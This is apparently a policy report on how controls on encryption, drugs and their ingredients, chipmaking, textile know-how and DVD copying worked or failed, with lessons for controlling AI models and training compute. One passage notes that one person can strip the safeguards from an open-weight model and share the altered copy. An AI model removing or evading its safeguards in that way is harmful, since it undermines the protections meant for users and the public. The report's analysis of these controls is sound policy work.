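Activists did that with version 5 in 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how they bought the code in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages and took it to Norway to scan, so as to stay within the law. Someone less careful about the law had already put a copy on a Dutch server, although MIT tried to block foreign users from its download page. Scanning 6,000 pages was tedious, but only one group had to do it. EFF used the same legal gap when it published the design of its DES machine only on paper, because posting it online might have been a crime.

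Foreign companies could also write their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey counted products, not sales, so it shows that a determined buyer had plenty of choice but not how many people used strong encryption.

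### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to control encryption with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. The chip used an 80-bit key, which was far too long at the time for anyone to find by trying every possibility. But the government kept a copy of a secret key built into each chip. During a call, the chip sent data identifying itself, so that investigators with legal authority could retrieve the stored key and listen. The administration was willing to let companies export Clipper phones because American agencies could still tap them.

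Nobody had to buy a phone that the United States government could tap, however, and people who wanted privacy could choose products that the government had no key to. ACM (1994), a society of computing professionals, reported that critics saw the scheme as a large step towards Big Brother. Foreign customers had even less reason to want such a phone.

The Clipper chip also had a technical flaw that let users evade government access. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that they could replace the chip's identifying block with a fake. The receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could keep generating fakes until one passed. The callers would then have strong encryption that the government could not unlock. Few people outside government bought Clipper phones. The scheme would have had a better chance if the government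 had banned products it could not unlock in the United States, but it never did.

The administration next tried to use export controls to promote a similar system. From late 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength if it included *key recovery*, a way for a third party to obtain the key. They could also export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the policy was partly meant to influence what Americans used, since most companies did not want to make separate domestic and export versions.

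Many businesses wanted spare encryption keys in case they lost their own, but they did not want the government to decide how the spare-key system worked. In a 1998 report reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues, an official advisory panel found that European governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. That year the administration stopped requiring exporters to promise that they would develop products with spare keys.

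### Code as speech

While officials argued with companies about key recovery, academics challenged the licences in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and it said he needed a licence for the program, his instructions in English and even his mathematical paper. The department dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

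In 1996 a federal court in California held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. It also held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official approval before publishing, like the one the Licensing Act imposed on English printers.

President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department late that year. Commerce normally exempted software that was publicly available or already on sale abroad, but it did not exempt encryption software. Clinton's order stated that the controls targeted what the software could do, not any information it contained. Bernstein challenged the new rules too and won again in 1997.

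The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the majority objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard it called "little better than no constraint at all". Officials could also refer an application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge the final decision in court. The dissenting judge argued that most people used encryption code to protect their messages, not to express ideas.

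The Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place. In February 2000 the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code online. He continued to challenge the remaining rules, and at a hearing in 2002 the government's lawyer promised not to enforce several of them. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), the case ended in July 2003, when the judge found that Bernstein lacked standing to sue.

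The 1999 opinion is not binding precedent because it was withdrawn, though people still cite it as proof that code is speech. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* is a better authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained controlled software. On 4 April 2000 the court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and this holding binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

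The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the relaxed version. It accepted that national security could outweigh free speech. In a third case, a judge in Washington had upheld the government's refusal to let Philip Karn export a disk containing code that he was free to export as a book. No appeals court ruling still in force has found the encryption controls unconstitutional. A separate dispute is whether the First Amendment also protects model weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code.

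### The 2000 relaxation

Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers after a technical review, except in seven countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists three controls that remained: a review before sale, reports afterwards, and a licensing process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

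Congress had not ordered any of this. Bills to loosen the controls failed in 1999 and 2000, though one had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the House. With that much opposition to the controls in Congress and Bernstein's case awaiting a rehearing, the administration may have preferred to relax the rules on its own terms.

### Failure or delay?

Critics of the controls point first to lost sales. The advisory panel's main example was Brokat, a German company that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market, and encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. An American company that could not supply the encryption might therefore lose a much larger contract. However, a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world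 markets. The losses were real, but Brokat's success doesn't show how large they were overall.

The controls also left weak encryption in products long after 2000. A browser and a secure website must agree on a cipher when they connect. Developers in the 1990s had included "export-grade" options so that American software could connect to its export versions, and many never removed them. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker between a browser and a website force the connection to use these options.

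Both attacks exploited 512-bit public keys, FREAK in a method called RSA and Logjam in one called Diffie–Hellman. These keys are longer than the ones in the table but much weaker than their length suggests, because an attacker can break them mathematically without trying every possibility. By the time of the attacks, breaking a 512-bit RSA key cost about $100 in rented computing. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to a flaw found in 2023 in a radio standard that police and other emergency services use. Developers share the blame because they had fifteen years before FREAK to remove the old options, but without the export rules they would have had little reason to add them.

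Defenders can reply that nobody expected the controls to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands for ever. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) identified delaying its spread as one of their two main purposes. The controls were much better at causing delay, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Netscape sold a 128-bit version to Americans but could not offer it as a free download. In a mailing-list post, *Re: SSL message broken*, Metzger (1995) guessed that 99 per cent of the public therefore had the 40-bit version. The law professor Michael Froomkin also wrote in *It Came From Planet Clipper* that export control probably slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States.

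Weak defaults are very useful to an agency that wants to read messages in bulk. A machine testing 88 billion keys a second could break about 14,000 40-bit sessions a day, but only about 77 56-bit sessions a year. Against 128-bit keys, the agency would need a method other than testing keys. Keeping ordinary users on 40 bits for most of the 1990s could therefore have helped the NSA a lot, even though careful targets had PGP.

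The controls plainly failed to stop determined users, but they worked on everyone else for a time. It is much harder to judge whether the delay justified the harm, because the public doesn't know what intelligence the NSA gained from it. The harm included exposing ordinary people's sessions to anyone with a fast enough computer, such as Twyman's. That was tolerable when people did little business online, but much less so as they started banking and shopping there.

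### What carries over to AI

Vermeer calls the history of encryption controls a cautionary tale. He argues that the controls worked at first because the NSA had persuaded academics to accept some limits, and failed after officials lost industry's support and set national security against economic strength. He concludes that the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users still got it. He therefore warns against AI policies that rely heavily on stopping the distribution of software or model weights. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to develop, he would rather follow the example of genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies worked out shared rules.

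This advice fits small models that run on ordinary computers, but it applies less well to large ones. Encryption needed no scarce hardware that governments could control. An ordinary personal computer could run PGP in 1991, and a copy protected a student in Oslo as well as it protected its author. But a leading AI model depends on specialised chips, both for training and for serving many users, and governments can try to control those chips.

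With encryption, the computing burden also fell mainly on the eavesdropper. A longer key requires almost no extra computing from the user, but each added bit doubles the eavesdropper's work. With AI, the person evading the control has to pay for the computing, and a more capable model usually needs more of it.

Defaults would probably matter less for AI, however. A weak encryption default limits even people who would prefer stronger encryption, because their recipients' software must be able to decrypt what they send. But someone who wants to misuse an AI model can download an unrestricted one and use it alone.

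## Drug schedules and controls on ingredients

Drug users need to restock repeatedly, so officials get many chances to interrupt the supply, whereas a program such as PGP had to leave the United States only once. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the main US drug law, lets registered companies and professionals supply certain drugs under close supervision and punishes people who make, sell or possess those drugs outside that system.

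### Five schedules and a closed system

The Act sorts the drugs it controls into five lists, called *schedules*, by medical use and risk of abuse and dependence. Congress left out alcohol and tobacco, which might otherwise have qualified.

| Schedule | Main criteria | Examples | Lawful access |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High potential for abuse, no accepted medical use | Heroin, LSD | Approved research only |
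| II | High potential for abuse, accepted medical use | Oxycodone, fentanyl, cocaine | Prescription, no refills |
| III | Less potential for abuse than I and II | Ketamine, anabolic steroids | Prescription, limited refills |
| IV | Less than III | Diazepam (Valium) | Prescription, limited refills |
| V | Less than IV | Cough medicines with a little codeine | Medical purposes, usually on prescription |

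The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes the legal supply of controlled drugs as a "closed system". Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but patients don't have to. The drugs pass only between registered parties until a pharmacist hands them to a patient. Each registered business must count its stock every two years and record every controlled drug it makes, receives or sells. Anyone ordering a Schedule I or II drug must do so in writing, with a copy to the DEA. Suppliers must also report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones.

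Quotas limit the legal supply of drugs that could be diverted. Each year the DEA decides how much of each Schedule I and II drug the country may produce, then divides the total among manufacturers. For many Schedule I drugs, the quotas it proposed for 2026 in the Federal Register (2025) were only 25 or 30 grams, enough only for laboratories.

Doctors and pharmacists are the last check before a patient gets a controlled drug. A prescription must have "a legitimate medical purpose", and the pharmacist who fills it shares responsibility for checking. A pharmacist can spot a forged signature fairly easily, but it is much harder to judge whether someone who complains of pain is telling the truth, and a wrong refusal hurts a person who is ill.

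### Leaks from the legal supply

Drugs reach illegal users through *diversion* or *illicit production*. In diversion, someone moves lawfully made drugs to a buyer who cannot legally have them, for example by stealing from a warehouse or selling prescriptions. In illicit production, the drug never enters the legal supply chain. Registration, records and quotas can prevent diversion, but they do not directly stop secret laboratories.

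Drug controls did not always prevent diversion. Between 2006 and 2012, distributors shipped about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills to American pharmacies and other buyers, according to DEA records that the *Washington Post* analysed in 2019. Many went to patients in pain, but enough were diverted to feed an epidemic of addiction. The DEA had the orders in its database. The controls were weak because distributors earned money from the orders they were supposed to question, and for a long time they risked little by approving them.

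The Justice Department had prosecuted individual doctors for decades, but according to the Congressional Research Service it first brought criminal trafficking charges against a distributor, Rochester Drug Cooperative, in April 2019. A jury convicted the company's former chief executive in 2022. That year the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruan v. United States* that prosecutors must prove that a registered prescriber knowingly or intentionally acted without authority. Prosecutors then dropped their case against another distributor, Miami-Luken, and its executives. In 2016, Congress had already made it harder for the DEA to suspend a registration immediately.

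The DEA now has to estimate the diversion of five opioids before it sets their quotas. For 2026 it collected prescription data from 31 states and three territories and looked for three warning signs: a patient getting opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days, a very high daily dose, and payment entirely in cash. It multiplied the expected share of patients with any of these signs by expected national sales, then added reported thefts and losses. For oxycodone this gave 347 kilograms, less than 1 per cent of a national quota of roughly 50 tonnes. Thefts and losses accounted for 44 of those kilograms.

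This estimate could be too high or too low. A patient may see three doctors because one retired, or pay cash after losing health insurance. The DEA believes such cases are rare. On the other hand, its method misses a patient with an ordinary prescription who sells half the pills.

### The 1995 action against two suppliers

People who make drugs illegally have no registration that the government could revoke, but they need ingredients. Many of those ingredients have legal uses and come from ordinary chemical companies. These companies can be a legal chokepoint, much as chip makers may be for AI. In 1988 Congress required companies to keep records of sales of certain chemicals and to notify the government of imports and exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, no other major chemical-producing country had mandatory controls of this kind at the time.

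Makers of methamphetamine, an illegal stimulant, then relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also used in asthma and cold medicines. The 1988 rules covered bulk powder but exempted finished medicines, so traffickers bought tablets instead. In May 1995, after Congress had narrowed the exemption, the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the ingredients used by American methamphetamine makers.

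*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used the sudden shortage to study what happens when a government cuts off an ingredient. It tracked prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after the government acted. Much of the data came from California.

| Measure | Largest change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
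| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 per cent. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, which suggests that fewer users were stealing to pay for the drug than officials might have assumed.

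These are very large effects for any drug policy. If hospital admissions halved at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, closing two businesses prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. That is a good result, even though the effect was temporary.

The two closures may not have caused the whole disruption. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that the DEA and foreign officials also blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for drug cartels in the 18 months ending in 1995. Comparing the months before and after May 1995 cannot fully separate the effects of the two efforts. But both targeted ingredients, so the study is still good evidence that an ingredient shortage can disrupt a drug market.

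Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that this was "quite possibly the DEA's greatest success" in disrupting the supply of a major drug. They attributed this success to the concentration of the ingredient market and doubted that the DEA could do the same to heroin or cocaine, whose raw materials come from many farms. The quick recovery suggests that even the market for methamphetamine ingredients was concentrated only until someone had a reason to find other suppliers.

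### Retail limits and the move to Mexico

Traffickers soon found new sources. In August 2000 federal agents finished *Operation Mountain Express*, in which they arrested more than 140 people and seized 10 metric tons of pseudoephedrine tablets. A later operation targeted bulk suppliers in Canada. The DEA announced warrants for 89 traffickers and said it had closed nine large laboratories in California during the investigation.

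Small-scale methamphetamine makers could buy cold medicine at a pharmacy. States began restricting these sales in 2004, and Congress followed in 2006 with a national law that put the medicines behind the counter. Every pharmacy and supermarket that sold them now had to check customers' identification, have them sign a logbook, and limit each customer to 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day.

Because states acted at different times, researchers could compare those with limits to those without. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that the state rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug. A few states went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found fewer small laboratories after such a law but no effect on the price of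 methamphetamine, and thought production might have moved out of state.

D'Este is more positive, arguing that the retail limits capped the epidemic and the crime that came with it. D'Este's estimates imply that a 1 per cent fall in the number of laboratories reduces crime by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, so a 36 per cent fall would mean roughly 7 to 11 per cent less crime. All these studies could be right. Small laboratories supply few people but cause fires, contaminate homes and may attract crime, so closing them can help the neighbours without making the drug scarce.

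Large producers in Mexico could easily replace what the small laboratories had made. Mexico tightened its rules on pseudoephedrine and banned most uses of it in 2008, but the producers switched to other ingredients. *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time* cites DEA data showing that methamphetamine seizures in Pennsylvania were 16 times as high in 2023 as in 2008, and it also describes falling prices and rising potency. More policing may explain part of the increase in seizures, but a shortage would not have made the drug cheaper and stronger. The DEA (2026) was still extending its ingredient controls in July, when it proposed listing another group of chemicals.

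### The OxyContin reformulation

A manufacturer can also make a legal drug harder to misuse. OxyContin, made by Purdue Pharma, is a tablet that releases oxycodone over many hours. People who misused it often crushed the tablet to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the tablet with one that was much harder to crush or dissolve. Doctors could prescribe the new tablet as before, so the change added a technical barrier to an existing legal control.

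*Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin* (Cicero, Ellis and Surratt, 2012) reports a survey of more than 2,500 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 per cent before the reformulation to 12.8 per cent 21 months later. In longer interviews with 103 people, about a quarter said they had found a way round the new formulation. Two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

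Two later studies estimated how this switch affected deaths. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths rose faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin before 2010. It estimated that the reformulation could explain up to 80 per cent of the tripling in the national heroin death rate after 2010. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the change, and estimated that each prescription opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

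The 80 per cent figure depends on an estimate of how heroin deaths would otherwise have changed in the states with the most misuse. Illegal fentanyl began to appear in heroin supplies around 2013 and reached states at different times, so it could account for some of the later gap between them. But heroin deaths had started rising well before then, and people in treatment described making the switch. The tablet worked as intended, but many users moved to a more dangerous drug.

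### New compounds and class-wide bans

Sellers can evade a ban on a listed drug by changing the drug slightly. The ordinary procedure for adding a drug to the list is slow. The DEA has to request a scientific evaluation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), invite public comments and offer a hearing. A federal appeals court noted in 2019 that petitions to reclassify drugs took about nine years on average.

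Since 1984 the DEA has been able to put a drug in Schedule I temporarily, after 30 days' notice, if it poses an imminent danger. The temporary order lasts two years and can be extended for a third while the agency works on a permanent one. On 1 July 2026 the DEA proposed to control four new synthetic opioids this way, and it controlled them on 27 August. Eight weeks is quick for a regulator, but a seller can profit from a new compound before officials identify it and decide to act.

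Congress tried to remove that head start in 1986 with a rule on *analogues*, drugs that are substantially similar to a Schedule I or II drug but not on any list. The law treats an analogue as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it, so sellers have tried to escape the rule by labelling their products "not for human consumption". Prosecutors can apply the rule quickly to a new drug, but each case is slow because they have to prove the similarity in court, often with competing expert witnesses.

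A class-wide ban defines a whole family of drugs in advance, so prosecutors only have to show that a compound belongs to it. In February 2018, the DEA imposed a temporary one on *fentanyl-related substances*, chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl. Congress made it permanent in July 2025 through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025).

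Class-wide bans are easier to enforce but less precise. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* points out that some of the banned substances are stronger than fentanyl and others weaker. Critics quoted in FEDagent's *HALT Fentanyl Act Signed into Law as DEA Updates on Drug Seizures* (2025) asked what the new law would change, since the substances had already been in Schedule I for seven years.

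It is hard to tell how much the 2018 ban achieved. New fentanyl variants became less common, but China, then the main source, introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019. Traffickers also had less need for variants once Mexican laboratories could make ordinary fentanyl cheaply. Ordinary fentanyl was already a controlled drug, so these traffickers weren't relying on a gap in the list.

Other sellers moved to *nitazenes*, a family of opioids that drug companies developed in the 1950s and never brought to market. Some are stronger than fentanyl, and the fentanyl ban doesn't cover them because they have a different structure. The DEA temporarily scheduled seven nitazenes in April 2022. They have since spread in Europe, where the European Union Drugs Agency linked them to nearly half of Estonia's drug deaths in 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency linked them to 333 deaths in 2024.

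The four opioids that the DEA scheduled in August 2026 belong to another family, the orphines. The European agency recorded 47 new psychoactive substances in 2024 and was monitoring more than 1,000. Each wider ban forces chemists to make a bigger change, which probably deters some of them. But it can leave users with a drug whose strength neither they nor their dealers know.

### What the controls cost patients and researchers

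When the DEA proposed its 2026 quotas, it received 5,044 comments, many from patients who said they had trouble filling prescriptions for pain or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The agency replied in *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) that the FDA listed no national shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone. Even without a national shortage, a patient's local pharmacy may have none in stock.

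Some of the difficulty comes from companies and doctors protecting themselves. After national legal settlements over opioids, distributors limited how much pharmacies could order. Commenters told the DEA that pharmacies were afraid to order more, even for dying patients, because a distributor might treat the increase as suspicious and end the contract. Patients also said that doctors prescribed too little because they feared prosecution. The DEA answered that its quotas don't limit individual pharmacies and that its rules don't restrict how much a doctor can prescribe. Both statements are correct, but distributors and doctors still risk punishment mainly for supplying too much.

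Quotas can also fall behind medical need when regulators estimate need from past sales, as Wosińska and Graham (2026) explain in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*. Suppose patients need 100 kilograms of a drug but the quota allows only 95. Sales can't exceed 95, so the regulator will set the next quota at about 95 again, even if need has grown to 103. Shortages also spread, because patients who can't get one medicine ask for another. The shortage of Adderall, an ADHD medicine, spread to two alternatives this way.

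The DEA says it also uses FDA forecasts and information from manufacturers, which should weaken this effect. But its forecasts can change quickly. According to Anson (2026), in *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*, the agency proposed a small cut in morphine production for 2026, then about a month later raised it by 10.5 per cent and cut oxycodone by more than 6 per cent. In November, with less than two months of the year left, it adjusted the 2026 quotas for several ADHD medicines under a provision on drug shortages. Wosinska, in *Fixing the controlled substance quota system*, argues that Congress should make the FDA responsible for setting quotas. The FDA already monitors shortages and medical need, though it has less experience of policing diversion.

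A drug stays in Schedule I partly because it has no accepted medical use, but scientists need permission to run the studies that might establish one. The 2025 fentanyl law streamlined the process for research on any Schedule I drug, as Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025) explains. *DEA Boosts Psychedelic Production Quotas For 2027 While Previewing Separate Marijuana Proposal* (Angell, 2026) reports that the DEA has also proposed much larger production quotas for some psychedelics for 2027. Research permits and prescriptions both give access based on professional need, as some AI companies now do for their most capable hosted models.

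### Legal and illegal supply compared

The DEA costs a little over $3 billion a year. Fees from registered businesses and professionals pay for its work to prevent diversion, and a doctor's registration costs $888 for three years. Overdoses killed 105,007 Americans in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline came from enforcement and how much from treatment, wider use of the overdose antidote naloxone, or a shrinking number of people at risk.

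Fentanyl offers the clearest comparison between legal and illegal supply because hospitals use it every day. The DEA estimated that only 105 grams would leak from the legal supply in 2026. In 2024 it seized nearly 8,000 pounds (about 3,600 kilograms) of illegal fentanyl powder and more than 60 million counterfeit pills. Even if only a tenth of the powder was fentanyl, that is over 3,000 times the expected leakage, and the seizures were certainly only part of the illegal supply.

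The legal supply is better controlled partly because its participants are easy to find and can lose a valuable business. The registration system wasn't enough by itself, since it let through huge numbers of pills when distributors had little to fear. Tighter control of the legal supply has less effect once illegal producers can serve the same customers. Commenters warned the DEA that patients who couldn't fill their prescriptions would turn to the illegal market, where a pill sold as oxycodone may contain an unknown dose of fentanyl.

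## Technical barriers and how long they last

Some products have a technical lock built in, such as Purdue's crush-resistant OxyContin tablet, which some users learned to defeat. Other technologies are hard to copy because production takes enormous scale and money, or because few people know how to do it. Rising costs have limited advanced chipmaking to very few companies, but employees tend to take know-how with them when they leave, and one person who breaks a lock can open it for everyone else. Control of leading AI models depends on a mixture of these barriers, and some of them are weakening fast.

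### Scale and cost in chipmaking

Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore started Intel in 1968 with $2.5 million from investors. Today, one factory for the most advanced chips costs about $20 billion. Each generation of smaller circuits needed more precise machines, and fewer firms could afford them. Roughly two dozen companies made leading chips around 2001, but now only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel make them in quantity.

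ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. Researchers began work on the method in the 1980s, and phones containing chips made this way first went on sale in 2019.

Having a finished chip to study doesn't help much. Soviet engineers copied American chips from the 1960s onwards and smuggled in Western equipment, but their industry stayed years behind because the leading chipmakers kept improving. This kind of barrier can grow over time.

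### Know-how and British textile machinery

Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Good carpenters, smiths and clockmakers could build his machines, but only if they knew exactly how the parts fitted together. Mill owners kept strangers out, and Parliament tried to keep the knowledge in Britain. An Act of 1718 punished people who recruited skilled workers to go abroad, and workers who ignored an order to return could lose their property. An Act of 1774 banned exports of cotton machinery, and another in 1781 extended the ban to models and plans.

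Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought spinning machines built by Americans who had never worked with Arkwright's, and he could not get them to run properly. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to New York without telling anyone his trade. With Brown's money and the help of local craftsmen, he rebuilt the machines largely from memory. They were spinning cotton at Pawtucket by the end of 1790, about 19 years after Arkwright's mill at Cromford opened. Some of that delay had other causes, including a war and a shortage of American labour.

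Customs officers could search crates but not Slater's memory. His workers later left to set up rival mills. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. By then, British machine makers wanted foreign customers.

### DVD locks and the law behind them

Film studios wanted copy protection before they would sell films on DVD. From 1996 most film discs used the Content Scramble System, which encrypted the film. Manufacturers could get the keys for their players only by signing a licence that restricted copying.

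This lock was unavoidably weak because every player sold to the public had to contain a key. In 1999 programmers found a key left exposed in a software player. That October Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, published DeCSS, a program that unlocked films on DVD. The system's keys were only 40 bits long and its design was poor, so other programmers soon worked out how to unlock discs without a stolen key.

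The studios then relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal in the United States to break such locks or distribute tools for doing so. They sued *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order forbidding the magazine to post the program or knowingly link to copies of it. The court accepted that code was speech but held that Congress could regulate what this code did. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen.

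The law was much more effective against companies. In 2004 American courts ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and in 2009 a judge blocked a similar product from RealNetworks. Shoppers therefore couldn't buy a mainstream DVD copier, though they could find a free one online. Without the licence and the Act, electronics companies would probably have sold copiers openly, and the lock would have stopped hardly anyone.

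The safeguards in an open-weight AI model have the same weakness, because one person can remove them and upload the altered model for others. Engineers have also proposed locks for AI chips, including location checks. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that extracting a powerful model from protected hardware might require compromising only one device, while breaking the rules on training would require compromising many chips. Even so, they think such locks would need inspectors in the factories, a register of chips and help from intelligence agencies.

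### What it costs to train a leading model

Developers measure training compute in *operations*, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that he also supported lowering the threshold for regulation to 10^25 operations.

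A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $139 million if Nvidia's H100 chips rent for $2 an hour. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, so 25,000 chips would finish it in about 116 days.

That is a small part of what a leading developer spends. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that money pays for serving customers and for experiments, many of which fail. A rival who already knew which methods worked could skip many experiments, so know-how is also a large part of the barrier.

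Chip production is concentrated, but chips are plentiful. *AI chips*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Broadcom shipped Google-designed processors with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The 25,000 in the example are about one-eightieth of that. The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, so a regulator in Washington can reach far more of it than a regulator anywhere else.

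### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations to reach today will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years.

In their main estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) find in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. Other researchers' estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, which over three years would mean a reduction of anywhere from 27-fold to 216,000-fold. The table keeps chip speeds and prices fixed, although both are improving.

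| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations after three years | Cost after three years | Years until eight H100s could do the run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | $5.1 million | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | $34,000 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 | $640 | 1.7 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Much recent progress has come from *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

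The highest figure comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher estimated how quickly the least compute needed to reach each of a series of benchmark scores fell between 2023 and 2025. The results ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. A critic replied that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible. When Scher removed both, the median was still 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. Scher's overall guess is twentyfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

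Scher measured how fast other developers catch up with an ability that someone has already reached. Their job is easier than the leader's because they know the ability can be reached and may be able to read about the methods. They can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it acquires some of that model's abilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of the original's training compute. The catch-up rate is the more useful rate for judging how long a control will last, because it determines when a second or a hundredth developer can afford to train a model with the same ability.

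Small developers may not benefit from some of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations at small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding others from the literature. Much of the rest depended on scale. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations but 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Someone with only a few chips would therefore gain less from such an invention than a large company. But these experiments were tiny by current standards, and better training data may help small developers more.

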